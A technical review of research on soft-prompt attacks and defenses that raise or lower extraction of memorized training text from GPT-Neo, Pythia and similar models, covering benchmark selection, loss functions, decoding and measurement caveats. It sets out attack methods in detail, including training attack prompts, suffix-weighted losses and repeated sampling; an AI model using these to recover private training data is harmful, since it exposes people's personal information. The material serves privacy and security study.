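# Using prompt tuning to raise or reduce the extraction of memorized training data

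## Memorized training data and how its extraction is measured

Large language models memorize some of their training text. Given the opening words of a memorized passage, a model will sometimes produce the rest word for word. In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) showed that placing a short trained input before those opening words can make the model recover more or fewer memorized passages, without changing the model itself. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one such input raised the share of test passages recovered in full from 45.0% to 54.3%. Another, trained to reduce recovery, cut the share to 1%.

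The main concern behind this work is privacy. Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a public contest in recovering training text, cites OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, which memorized one person's name, email address, phone and fax numbers and physical address. How large the overall risk appears depends heavily on what counts as recovery and which passages are tested.

### Predicting the next token

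Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before a language model processes it. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. It uses the embeddings so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, it picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that really comes next receives a higher probability. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token to which the model gave 90% costs 0.11; a token to which it gave 1% costs 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over N tokens:

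perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all tokens before it) )

Lower perplexity means better prediction. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses perplexity to rank candidate continuations, expecting the correct one to have a low value. Ozdayi and colleagues use it to check how well a model still predicts ordinary text. On text held back from training, they measured a perplexity of about 9.2 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

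Extraction also depends on the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same input always gives the same output. The resulting sequence may not be the most probable one overall, and finding that sequence exactly is intractable. Beam search approximates it by keeping several partial continuations, extending all of them, and retaining the best few at each step. Chatbots and other products more often sample, drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability.

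### What counts as memorized

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition. It splits a training passage into a prefix of k tokens and the suffix that follows. The suffix is k-extractable if the model generates it exactly from the prefix with greedy decoding. The paper's example is a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model generates the right number when prompted with "My phone number is", that number is extractable with four words of context.

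Under this definition, the result can change with the input. Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text. They could extract 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450 tokens. The weights were the same in both tests, so about a third of the sample was memorized text that the shorter prefix failed to extract. A sequence is therefore best called memorized if the model can reproduce it word for word under *some* input, and any measured extraction rate is best treated as a lower bound on memorization. Ozdayi and colleagues examined whether a trained input can partly substitute for a longer prefix.

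Extraction rates can also overstate memorization, because a model can complete some text without having seen it, such as a run of consecutive numbers. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%, so most of that model's correct completions came from memorization.

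Ozdayi and colleagues report two measures. The exact extraction rate is the share of test passages whose whole suffix the model generates without a wrong token. The fractional extraction rate is the share of generated tokens that are correct and in the right position. They use both because a credit card number is useless to a thief if one digit is wrong, but a private letter with a few wrong words still reveals its meaning.

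Researchers still use the strict measure, and its strictness affects what they observe. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked models through training with k set to 32 and found that exact extractability lags behind memorization measured token by token.

### Training an input instead of a model

A developer can change a model's behavior by rewriting the prompt, but has to find the right wording by trial and error. Fine-tuning, which continues the training and changes the weights, is more powerful but produces a separate copy of the whole model for every task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed prompt tuning as an option between the two in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*.

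Prompt tuning works on the embeddings. An input of n tokens reaches the model as a table of n rows, one embedding per row. Prompt tuning adds p extra rows, called the soft prompt, to the top of this table. A training program runs the model on example inputs, computes the loss on the desired outputs, calculates how that loss would change with each number in the extra rows, and adjusts those numbers slightly. It repeats this many times without changing the model's weights. The extra rows don't have to match the embeddings of real tokens, so a soft prompt can be an input that nobody could type.

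For an 11-billion-parameter model, a soft prompt of five rows has only 20,480 numbers to train. Lester and colleagues used prompt tuning for ordinary language tasks, where it matched fine-tuning on their largest model but fell behind on smaller ones. They mostly could not interpret the rows that training produced.

Ozdayi and colleagues used the same mechanism for a different goal, changing how much memorized text can be extracted from a model. They trained soft prompts of two kinds: attack prompts, which raise extraction, and defense prompts, which lower it and which the model's owner adds to every query. They trained each prompt on one set of passages and tested it on another, so the prompt cannot simply store the test suffixes. Text extracted with an attack prompt must therefore come from the model's frozen weights or be guessable.

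Ozdayi and colleagues assume a white-box attacker for the attack prompt and a black-box attacker for the defense prompt. A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradients, which training a soft prompt requires, and can insert vectors after the step that converts text to embeddings, which using one requires. Anyone has this access to a model whose weights are public. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the reply, typically through a company's API.

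### The test bed and its selected passages

The experiments use the 125-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo. The research group EleutherAI trained both on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, source code and other text. The models and their training data are public, so anyone can check a generated suffix against the original.

The test passages come from the Language Model Extraction Benchmark, the dataset behind Google Research's contest. It has 20,000 passages from the Pile, of which the organizers released 15,000 for developing attacks. Each passage has a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. Carlini and colleagues found that 50 tokens of this text average about 25 words, so the task is to continue a sentence or two with the next sentence or two. Ozdayi and colleagues trained on 14,000 passages and tested on the remaining 1,000, repeating this five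 times with a new random split each time. Their baseline, which gives the model only the prefix and uses greedy decoding, recovers 16.9% of suffixes from the smaller model and 45.0% from the larger.

It would be easy to read that 45.0% as the share of the Pile that the larger model has memorized. It is nothing of the kind, because Google Research picked passages that were meant to be "somewhat easy-to-extract". Every passage had to pass two tests:

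- Some prefix length, possibly longer than 50 tokens, makes the model generate the suffix exactly.
- The 50-token prefix has only one continuation anywhere in the Pile.

The first condition means that the benchmark contains only text already known to be extractable in some way. Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023), who study a related attack in *ETHICIST*, therefore warn that extraction rates on the benchmark may be higher than for randomly chosen prefixes. The contest targeted the 1.3-billion-parameter model. If the baseline for that model misses 55% of the suffixes, the model could still produce most of the missed ones from a different prefix, so an attack has roughly that much room to improve. The condition does not ensure that the same is true of the 125-million-parameter model.

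The second condition removes an ambiguity in scoring. If a prefix has several continuations in the training data, a model may reproduce one perfectly and still fail because the test expected another. This is common in repeated text. For passages that occur about 100 times in the Pile, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, while 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

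Models appear to reproduce only a small share of text that was not selected for being extractable. The closest comparison is in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which used the same 50-token prefixes and suffixes and greedy decoding on 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. Pythia 1B, which is similar in size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and was trained on the same collection, reproduced 0.76% of the suffixes. GPT-Neo reproduced fewer. Emails are not representative of the Pile, but a broader estimate is also low. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) used 32-token prefixes and suffixes and found that Pythia-12B, about nine times the size of that GPT-Neo model, had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences.

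Longer prefixes give higher extraction rates. With 950 tokens of context, Carlini and colleagues extracted 4% of uniformly random Pile passages from the smallest GPT-Neo and 7% from a 6-billion-parameter model. The rate was 2% for GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. The researchers conclude that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a 50-token prefix, a rate of about 1% on ordinary Pile text seems a reasonable guess. A gain of 9.3 percentage points on the benchmark therefore does not imply the same gain on the training data as a whole.

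### What one wrong token does

Exact match is a strict standard because one wrong token in 50 counts as a failure. If the model gets each token right with the same probability q, independently of the others, it gets all 50 right with probability q⁵⁰. An exact extraction rate of 45% then requires q = 98.4%, and the 54.3% reached with the attack prompt requires q = 98.8%, a gain of only about four correct tokens in a thousand. The defense prompt leaves the larger model with a rate of 1%, which requires q = 91.2%, so the model would still get more than nine in ten tokens right.

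This is a simplification, because errors are not independent. If they were, the fractional extraction rate of the undefended model would also be 98.4%, but Ozdayi and colleagues measured 63.4%. Since 45.0% of the passages came out perfectly, the other 55% must have averaged only about a third of their tokens correct. With the defense prompt the fractional rate was 12.8%, so the defense changes far more than an occasional token. Biderman and colleagues also began by assuming a constant success rate per token, but dropped the assumption after plotting the scores of Pythia-12B, because far too many sequences had a perfect score.

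Greedy decoding explains much of this clustering, since each wrong token becomes part of the context for the tokens after it. Hayes and colleagues trace one case in Pythia 12B, where the model reproduces the first 36 tokens of a suffix correctly. At the next position it ranks the correct token second, so greedy decoding picks the wrong one and the output diverges from the original. If it had chosen the second-ranked token there, every remaining token would have been correct. In another example, about a Polish village, the model writes "south-west" where the original has "east". The rest of the sentence is almost identical to the original, but the longer phrase shifts the later tokens, so they are counted as wrong when the two texts are compared position by position.

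An attacker who samples can get past such a slip by trying again. In the 36-token case, the sampling method that Hayes and colleagues used produces the full suffix with a probability of 16.2% per attempt, or about once in six tries. In general, if one attempt succeeds with probability s, the number of attempts n needed to succeed at least once with probability p is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − s)

which here gives 14 attempts for a 90% chance. Counted over many attempts, extraction looks much worse than the greedy rate suggests. For Pythia 2.8B on the Enron emails the greedy rate is 1.3%, and the most that repeated sampling could recover is 9.04%. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, likewise found that the usual extraction rate understates leakage from models that sample, by a factor of up to 2.14. With only a few attempts the comparison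 reverses: to have an even chance of extracting as many of the emails as greedy decoding does, an attacker needs more than 17 samples per prefix.

The choice of measure can change which of two models looks safer. Pythia 1B leaks more of the Enron emails than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo by the greedy rate, but Hayes and colleagues found that GPT-Neo leaks more under repeated sampling, at every number of attempts they tried.

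## How a trained prompt raises extraction

To train an attack prompt, an attacker needs the model's weights and a sample of passages from its training data. Each passage is split into a prefix and the suffix that the prompt is trained to make the model produce. The attacker then uses the trained prompt to try to extract the rest of other passages for which they know only the prefix, such as a private email with a predictable opening.

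An attacker can often get the sample from public data. Zhang and colleagues, who assume the same kind of attacker, point out that the training sets of large models generally include sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The attacker can use training text found there to extract the rest.

### Training the prompt

The attack prompt is a table of l × e numbers, where l is the prompt length, chosen by the attacker, and e is the size of the model's embeddings. The two GPT-Neo models have embedding sizes of 768 and 2,048, so a prompt of length 100 contains 76,800 numbers for the smaller model and 204,800 for the larger. Even 204,800 is less than 0.02% of the number of weights in the larger model.

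Ozdayi and colleagues filled the table with the embeddings of random words, then adjusted it by prompt tuning. Training went through the 14,000 training passages 15 times, in batches of 128. They trained a new prompt for each of the five random splits, which took about 0.9 hours per prompt on a cloud machine with eight GPUs, so the attack takes little compute for anyone who already has the weights.

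They compared two losses. Let P be the soft prompt and x₁ … x₁₀₀ the tokens of a passage, of which the first 50 form the prefix. The whole-sequence loss is the ordinary training loss of a language model, with the prompt added:

whole-sequence loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | P, x₁ … xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to 100

The suffix-only loss, which Ozdayi and colleagues call "aligned CLM", leaves out the first half of the sum:

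suffix-only loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | P, x₁ … xₜ₋₁), for t = 51 to 100

The model still receives the prefix in both cases, but the suffix-only loss doesn't penalize bad predictions of it. Zhang and colleagues also divide the loss by the number of suffix tokens, which doesn't change which prompt is best when all suffixes have the same length.

The suffix-only loss fits the task better because the attacker already has the prefix, so predicting it better doesn't help extraction. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, measured an average loss of only 0.20 per token on the benchmark suffixes for the larger model without any prompt. On ordinary Pile text the average is about 2.2, the logarithm of the perplexity of 9.2. The model probably predicts prefix tokens less well than suffix tokens because it has less context for them.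 If so, the prefix accounts for most of the whole-sequence loss, and training on that loss mainly teaches the prompt to improve predictions of text the attacker already has.

Prompts trained with either loss beat the baseline at every length tested. The suffix-only loss gave the best results, so Ozdayi and colleagues used it for all their other experiments. They did not investigate why it works better.

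Even the suffix-only loss is an imperfect stand-in for exact extraction. Raising the probability of a correct token from 60% to 95% lowers the loss but doesn't change the output of greedy decoding, which already picks that token. During training, the model also predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens of the suffix, but at test time it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Ozdayi and colleagues expected better losses to extract more, and *CoSPED* (Yang, Fok and Thing, 2025) later reached a 65.2% extraction rate on the larger model with new losses and a different decoding method.

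### What a gain of nine points means

The table gives the main results for a prompt of length 100, with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens and greedy decoding.

| Model | Prefix only | With attack prompt | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain | Gain as a share of suffixes missed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 16.9% | 25.8% | 8.9 | 53% | 11% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.0% | 54.3% | 9.3 | 21% | 17% |

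The attack raises the larger model's extraction rate by 9.3 percentage points from a baseline of 45.0%. It recovers about 93 more passages in every thousand, which is 21% more than the baseline recovered. Describing this as a 9% increase could mislead readers, since a 9% relative increase would raise the rate only to about 49%.

The paper's abstract can also mislead readers, because Ozdayi and colleagues give the attack's effect in percentage points (9.3) and the defense's effect as a relative reduction (97.7%). On the larger model, the attack raises extraction by 9.3 points, or 21%, and the defense lowers it by 44.0 points, or 97.7%. Other researchers also differ in how they report changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a rise from 51.3% to 60.8% as a "9.5%" improvement, meaning percentage points. Wang, Bao and colleagues list a rise from 46.0% to 53.2% in their rerun of the attack as 15.65%,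 meaning relative change.

Which model looks more exposed also depends on how the gain is measured. The two gains are nearly equal in percentage points. The smaller model's relative gain is more than twice as large, because that model starts from a low baseline. The larger model gains more as a share of the suffixes that the baseline missed. We can conclude little from any of these rankings, because the benchmark targets the larger model.

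The gains are well above the variation between runs. Across the five runs, the baseline rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. The second figure is about what drawing 1,000 test passages at random would produce.

### Varying the lengths and the decoding

Ozdayi and colleagues varied the lengths of the prompt, suffix and prefix, and the number of candidates in beam search. The fractional extraction rate followed the same trends as the exact rate in all four experiments.

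They tried prompts of between 1 and 150 rows. Extraction rises with prompt length and levels off at about 100 rows. Overfitting does not seem to explain the plateau, because the loss on the test passages did not go up during training. They conclude that, with this loss function, adding more trained numbers eventually stops helping. Similar plateaus occur in other tasks. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang trained extra vectors for every layer of a model and found that performance peaked at a length of 200 for summarizing text and 10 for describing tables, then fell slightly.

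Extraction falls roughly exponentially as suffixes get longer, as expected when each further token is another chance to fail. But the gain from the prompt grows. On the larger model, a prompt of length 100 adds 5.3 points for suffixes of five tokens and 9.3 points for suffixes of 50. If the prompt improved the model's chances by the same small amount at every token, the 50-token results would imply a gain of less than two points after five tokens. The actual gain is larger, so much of the benefit seems to come at the start of the suffix, where a wrong token changes the rest of the output.

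Extraction rises roughly logarithmically with prefix length, both with and without the trained prompt, but the gap between the two narrows. Ozdayi and colleagues infer that the attack is most useful to someone who knows little of the target passage. The narrowing gap fits the idea that a trained prompt can partly replace missing context. A simpler explanation is that a longer prefix leaves fewer passages for the prompt to add, since every passage in the benchmark is extractable with some prefix.

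Dilution may also contribute. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that trained vectors and input text share a fixed amount of influence inside the model, so the vectors matter less as the text gets longer. The extraction results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Beam search gives the highest extraction rates in the paper. The larger model reaches 61.4% with 20 candidates and a prompt of length 150, and the smaller reaches 28.3% with 15 candidates and a prompt of length 100. Most of the improvement comes between one candidate and five, after which the rates flatten or oscillate. The baselines of 45.0% and 16.9% use greedy decoding, so they are not directly comparable with these figures. Beam search can recover from errors that greedy decoding cannot, with or without a trained prompt, so part of the difference between 45.0% and 61.4% comes from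 the decoding method.

### Why one prompt works on unseen passages

The same 100 rows go in front of every test prefix, whether it comes from source code or an email, and they contain nothing specific to any one passage. Why they help is an open question. Ozdayi and colleagues did not analyze what their prompts converge to or which passages became extractable.

One possibility is that the prompt itself stores text. Theoretical results make this more plausible. Earlier proofs showed that a soft prompt can in principle make a model reproduce an entire finite dataset, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a suitable soft prompt can make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate any function in a broad class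 of smooth functions.

Testing on separate passages largely, but not completely, rules out text stored in the prompt as the source of the gain. A random split can still put related passages in both the training and test sets, such as two excerpts from the same widely copied software license.

Extra length alone is not enough to raise extraction. Wang, Bao and colleagues put a fixed sequence of ordinary tokens, the first 50 in the model's vocabulary, before each prefix, and extraction on the larger model fell from 46.0% to 39.2%. They did not test whether a well-chosen sentence would do better than an arbitrary string of tokens.

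The best-known theory of what such prompts can do comes from Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* It concerns attention, the step in each layer of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text. For every position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from that position and the earlier ones, with weights that sum to 1. A soft prompt adds more vectors to the average. For a prompt with one row, the result at position i in the first layer is

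new output = (1 − αᵢ) · old output + αᵢ · v

Here v is a vector computed from the prompt, identical for every passage, and αᵢ is the share of attention that position i gives to the prompt. The prompt takes some attention away from the text but cannot change how the rest is divided, so a word that received twice as much attention as another still does. In that layer, the prompt can only push the output toward v, by an amount that depends on the text.

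Fine-tuning has no such restriction, and Petrov and colleagues showed the difference on toy problems. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a trained vector reached 0%. They trained another small model on four tasks without indicating which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Training a single vector for each task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. With a 40-layer model, trained vectors could also combine two familiar tasks, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but they reached only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill. Petrov and colleagues conclude that training a vector can bring out skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach it new ones.

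A prefix often leaves the model with several plausible continuations, and under this theory a trained prompt could raise extraction by pushing the model toward the memorized one. If the model handles recitation in a similar way for different passages, the same constant push could work for all of them. This would explain why one prompt works across unrelated texts and why much of its benefit seems to come in the first few tokens. This account is still a hypothesis, because Petrov and colleagues did not test their theory on extraction, and they leave open how far its limits apply to large models.

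These limits may not apply strictly. The equation is exact only in the first layer, where the prompt has not yet changed the text's vectors. From the second layer on, attention works with vectors that the prompt has already shifted, so its pattern can change too, as Petrov and colleagues themselves show. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that trained vectors significantly altered attention patterns in large models. The two GPT-Neo models have 12 and 24 layers, so these indirect effects could occur in most of their layers.

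In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with unknown biases, then trained soft prompts to make the networks predict one particular coin. Six trained vectors were enough for optimal predictions, and they worked better as a prompt than the best possible sequence of six real coin flips. No prompt could make the networks predict optimally for a mixture of two different coins.

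On this view, an attack prompt would act as evidence that the passage belongs to the part of the Pile that the model can reproduce. The result for two coins suggests that one fixed prompt may not suit all the target passages, which also form a mixture of code, correspondence and other text. Genewein and colleagues also found that soft prompts could turn untrained networks into good predictors of coin flips. A soft prompt can therefore do more than bring out what a model has already learned, and some of a gain in extraction may come from better guessing. GPT-2 offers a rough check because it was not trained on the Pile. Its 1.5-billion-parameter version reproduces only 1.9% of the benchmark suffixes, so few of them are easy to guess. Training an attack prompt for GPT-2 would have shown how much such a prompt improves guessing alone, but Ozdayi and colleagues did not do this.

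## Later tests of the attack on other models and with stronger prompts

Ozdayi's attack also works on models it was not developed on. Wang, Bao and colleagues, calling it "CSP", reran it on ten models from three families, and it raised the exact extraction rate on all ten. They also built a stronger version, in which the soft prompt changes with the prefix.

| Model | Prefix only | Fixed prompt (Ozdayi's attack) | Prefix-dependent prompt |
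|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 18.9% | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 46.0% | 53.2% | 65.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 54.0% | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.6% | 31.8% | 51.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.6% | 49.7% | 61.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.7% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.1% | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 6.2% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 9.1% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

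For the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the test passages come from the same benchmark that Ozdayi and colleagues used. The fixed prompt adds between 5.0 and 10.1 points on these models. On GPT-Neo 1.3B it adds 7.2 points, a little less than the original 9.3, but the prompts had 50 rows instead of 100 and the test passages were different. The table has one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. The gain does not seem to shrink as models get larger, since it is 8.2 points for the smallest Pythia model and 8.7 for the largest.

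On the StarCoderBase models, which generate source code, the attack raises the extraction rate by only about one percentage point. This is a relative gain of 10 to 15%, compared with 13 to 35% on the benchmark. The most likely reason for the smaller gain is that Wang, Bao and colleagues took the passages from a random sample of the models' training code, in Java, C#, Go and SQL, whereas the benchmark contains only text already known to be extractable. The code experiment is therefore the best available indication of how well the attack works on unselected training data.

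### A different prompt for each passage

The coin-flip experiments described earlier suggested that one fixed prompt may not suit a mixture of different texts. Wang, Bao and colleagues test this idea on extraction with a prefix-dependent soft prompt. They train a second network, the generator, to read a prefix and produce 50 rows for that prefix alone, rather than training the rows directly. The target model then receives those rows followed by the prefix. Training uses the suffix-only loss and changes only the generator's weights.

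The method extracted nothing from any of the three GPT-Neo models when the generator started with random weights, apparently because the generator's output was too different from the embeddings the models normally receive. The researchers therefore copied the target model's embedding layer into the generator and set some of its other weights to zero, so that each block initially passes its input through unchanged. Training then starts from a prompt that closely resembles the prefix.

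Without training, giving GPT-Neo 1.3B the prefix twice reduced extraction from 46.0% to 10.0%, presumably because the model predicted that the text would repeat again. With the trained generator, extraction was 65.1%.

The smallest model gained the most. Its rate rose from 18.9% to 42.1%, a relative increase of 122.75%. (The paper's abstract gives 112.75%, which does not match the rates in its own table.)

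Wang, Bao and colleagues tested whether the gain came from adapting to the prefix or just from using a larger trained component. They gave the generator the same fixed tokens every time, so it produced one prompt for all passages. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, this version extracted 63.0%, slightly less than the 64.1% from Ozdayi's method, while the version given the prefix extracted 70.2%. Pythia 2.8B and StarCoderBase 3B showed the same pattern, so the extra network helps only when it receives the prefix.

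That result doesn't show how the generator uses the prefix. The generator might learn which prompts make the target model reproduce a particular kind of text. It might also infer something about the likely continuation and supply that as a hint, which a fixed prompt cannot do.

Average loss is an imperfect guide to exact extraction. On Pythia 6.9B, the prefix-dependent prompt extracts 5.4 points more than the fixed prompt, but their average losses on the test suffixes are almost identical, at 0.062 and 0.063 respectively.

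### Training on the hardest tokens

Zhang and colleagues had already addressed this problem in their attack, Ethicist. Two 50-token suffixes can both have an average loss of about 0.10, even though greedy decoding reproduces the first exactly and almost certainly fails on the second. This happens when the model gives every correct token in the first suffix a probability of 90%, but in the second gives 49 of the correct tokens 99% and the last one 1%.

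Ethicist therefore adds a smoothing loss, which counts the worst tokens again:

total loss = average loss over the suffix + 0.7 × average loss over its five worst tokens

For a 50-token suffix, each of those five tokens gets eight times the weight of an ordinary one. The program picks the five again at every step, so a token drops out of the group once the prompt has made it likely enough.

The attack also replaces greedy decoding. It draws 100 candidate suffixes for each prefix, using a form of sampling that discards improbable tokens, and scores each distinct candidate T as follows:

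confidence(T) = r(T) · p(T) / Σ r(T′) · p(T′)

Here r is the number of times the candidate came up, p is the probability the model gives it, and the sum is over all distinct candidates for that prefix. An attacker needs a score like this because they cannot check their answers. Raw probabilities are poor for comparing answers across prefixes because text made of common words gets a higher probability whether or not it is correct. Repetition is a better sign of correctness, since Ethicist's correct answers came up 85 times in 100 on average and its wrong answers 30 times.

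Zhang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, which separates the effect of the prompt from that of decoding. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, sampling and ranking by perplexity recovered 51.3% of suffixes without a trained prompt. Adding a plain trained prompt raised this by 9.5 percentage points to 60.8%. Adding the smoothing loss and the confidence score, which completes the full method, raised it another 2.0 points to 62.8%.

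The 9.5 points are very close to the 9.3 that Ozdayi and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, so better decoding and a trained prompt seem to help largely independently. The 51.3% is about six points above Ozdayi's greedy baseline of 45.0%, though on different test passages. Crediting the prompt with the whole difference between Ethicist's 62.8% and that 45.0% would overstate its effect by more than half.

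The confidence score has only a small effect on the overall rate, but it matters more to an attacker who wants few wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues sorted the answers from most to least confident and stopped at the hundredth wrong one. By then, the full method had recovered 53.8% of all suffixes, compared with 47.5% when answers were ranked by perplexity. For 31% of prefixes, the correct suffix never appeared among the 100 candidates, so most of the remaining failures were not ranking errors.

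### CoSPED and its comparisons

Yang and colleagues extended this approach in CoSPED, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They tried 16 combinations of losses, most of which put extra weight on difficult tokens. The best combined Ethicist's smoothing loss, a loss that reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts well, and a penalty on particular tokens that the prompted model often got wrong. It reached 64.9%, against 61.2% for the plain suffix loss and 62.7% with smoothing alone. If they used the same test passages to choose the best combination, chance probably inflated its result a little.

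CoSPED's main result is an extraction rate of 65.2% on GPT-Neo 1.3B, which Yang and colleagues compare with 62.3% for Ethicist and 54.3% for Ozdayi's method. They probably copied those two figures from the earlier papers, because their averages for five comparison methods, including 45.0% for the prefix-only baseline, all match published ones to the decimal, which would be very unlikely in a rerun. The 10.9-point gap between CoSPED and Ozdayi's method may therefore reflect differences in decoding and test passages as well as the effect of the new losses. The 62.3% is also the rate for Ethicist without its confidence score.

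The paper's second comparison, which uses longer prefixes, appears to be a real rerun of the earlier methods, because the earlier papers do not list those settings. The methods rank in the same order, and the gap at a 50-token prefix is again 10.9 points. CoSPED's advantage over Ozdayi's method therefore seems real, although part of it probably still comes from decoding.

CoSPED and the prefix-dependent prompt cannot be ranked, because their rates on GPT-Neo 1.3B, 65.2% and 65.1%, come from different splits and probably different decoding. Wang, Bao and colleagues report a baseline close to Ozdayi's greedy one, which suggests that they used greedy decoding too. If so, beam search or repeated sampling might raise their method's rate by several points.

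### More of the true text helps more than any prompt

The same rerun shows how much the prefix itself matters. These are the exact extraction rates on GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Method | Prompt length | 50-token prefix | 100-token prefix | 150-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi | 20 | 50.0% | 75.8% | 91.9% |
| Ozdayi | 100 | 53.6% | 76.2% | 92.5% |
| Ethicist | 100 | 61.2% | 79.3% | 94.5% |
| CoSPED | 100 | 64.5% | 80.8% | 95.1% |

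With the weakest prompt in the table, lengthening the prefix from the original passage from 50 to 100 tokens raises extraction by 25.8 points. Switching to the strongest prompt while keeping the 50-token prefix raises it by only 14.5 points. With a 150-token prefix, all the methods are within about three points of each other.

The rates are so high partly because of the benchmark's selection rule. Still, the comparison suggests that a trained prompt is valuable mainly to an attacker who has only the opening of a passage. A developer who wants to measure memorization has the training data and can use longer prefixes instead.

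Yang and colleagues also tested Pythia 1.4B, where CoSPED extracted 51.7% with a 50-token prefix. They attribute the lower rate to Pythia's architecture, which they think makes the model harder to manipulate with a soft prompt. Two other explanations seem more likely. The benchmark's organizers chose passages that GPT-Neo 1.3B could reproduce, and Pythia may not have memorized the same ones. The passages were also stored as GPT-2 tokens, which GPT-Neo uses but Pythia does not, so the researchers adapted them with padding.

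Wang, Bao and colleagues had earlier extracted 61.7% from the same Pythia model, only 3.4 points less than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, which also counts against the architectural explanation. Yang and colleagues write that no one had previously tried such attacks on Pythia, so they do not discuss this result.

### Recall or better guessing

All these studies treat a higher extraction rate as evidence that more memorized text was recovered, but some of the gain could come from better guessing. Testing on separate passages keeps a prompt from storing the answers, but the prompt can still learn general features of the benchmark's text, such as how its license notices are worded or its code is laid out. That knowledge would help the model complete even passages it had never seen in training.

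Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that anyone claiming memorization must also run the same procedure on similar text that the model did not train on. In an extreme case, the researchers asked a version of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, to repeat a passage given in the prompt. It copied 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones. If they had tested only the training passages, the copying would have looked like extraction.

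The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and Wikipedia text from before and after the model's training cutoff. With greedy decoding from a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of training passages and about 1.8% of unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be guessing. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of training passages and for only one of the 5,000 unseen passages, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

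This is good evidence that a model almost never guesses 50 tokens of ordinary prose exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) supports this too, reporting that unseen text had a probability of zero or one many orders of magnitude lower than training text. If guessing alone explained Ozdayi's gain, a model given the attack prompt would have to guess 50 tokens correctly for about 93 more passages in every thousand. Most of the gain is therefore probably recall.

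This evidence is not proof, because none of these controls used a trained prompt, and optimizing a prompt can change the result. Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this with a method that searches for a short string of tokens that elicits a chosen sentence. It made Llama 2 13B produce a basketball player's remark from 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The comparison with soft prompts is loose, however, because the search was given the target sentence and the string it found contained several of that sentence's words, whereas an attack prompt is trained without access to the test suffixes.

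The missing control is to repeat the whole attack on text the model never saw, training a soft prompt on one set of unseen passages and testing it on another. If extraction of unseen text rose from 0% to 1%, for example, one percentage point of the gain on training text could come from guessing. This control is even more important for the prefix-dependent method, because its generator can respond to the content of each passage.

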